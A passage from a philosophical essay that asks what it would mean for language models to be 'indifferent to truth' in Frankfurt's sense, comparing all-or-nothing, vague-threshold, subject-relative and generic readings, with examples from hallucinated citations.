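On Frankfurt's test, even a weak regard for truth rules out indifference, which suggests that indifference, like emptiness, is absolute. "Language models are indifferent to truth" would then mean that truth plays no part in their answers, and a single clear case of truth guiding an answer would make the sentence false of that model. Even the eager system, with its difference of 0.05, might not count as indifferent. This reading keeps the strong meaning of "indifferent", but it makes the sentence very easy to refute, and refuting it gives users almost no reason to trust a model.

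Indifference to truth might instead be like baldness. A man with three hairs is bald although he has some hair, and no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. On this view, a model is indifferent if truth has too little influence on what it says. The claim that models are indifferent could then be true of some and false of others, with no definite answer for those in between. It could also become false gradually, so a critic might have been right about the chatbots of 2022 and wrong about the best ones of 2026, even though no single release made the difference.

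A threshold for indifference to truth makes more sense if it applies to the weight that truth has against other aims than if it applies to the difference measure. A low score on that measure cannot be enough for indifference. A short-sighted birdwatcher who tries hard may identify birds barely better than chance, but he is not indifferent to which bird he is looking at. The boy who blames the cat whatever happened scores 0, and he is not indifferent either. To measure how much weight truth has, researchers could test how much pressure it takes to make a model give a false answer to a question that it otherwise answers correctly.

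Roush's idea that the threshold depends on how serious errors would be doesn't apply to indifference. A nurse may need the model to be more sensitive than a quiz player does before relying on its answer, but the model doesn't become more indifferent because a nurse is reading the answer.

Indifference to truth can also vary by subject. A man may check every figure in his company's accounts and then repeat gossip without caring whether it is true. A model might likewise be sensitive to the truth about capitals but indifferent to it about citations. A critic who calls language models indifferent to truth would then need to say which models and which subjects. The contrast between Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about Michael Jordan and Andrej Karpathy fits this view well.

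But "citations" may still be too broad, since models invent fewer references on topics with a large literature. If critics keep dividing until every answer is its own category, calling a model indifferent about one answer won't help predict the next. Under Reynolds's rule, researchers should fix the target and the task before they look at the results, so that they cannot redraw the boundaries to fit. They might decide, for example, to test references on topics with fewer than 1,000 published works.

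He also suggests that a system gives false answers because the facts have no way to influence them, whereas critics who follow Frankfurt say the system does not care about the facts. Facts can influence a system's answers on one subject but not on another, so his explanation applies to particular subjects rather than to the system as a whole.

The local view is compatible with either of the others, because indifference to the truth about citations could be all-or-nothing or have a vague threshold. It is the most useful view for interpreting the experiments, which have found large differences between topics and situations within the same model.

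Critics could still defend the sentence as a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "dogs have four legs". A three-legged dog does not refute that, because something has gone wrong with the dog. Critics would then have to show that language models are normally indifferent to truth and that answers guided by truth are the exceptions. That may be plausible for references on obscure topics, but it is much less plausible for capitals, where the usual answer is correct because the training texts recorded the facts.
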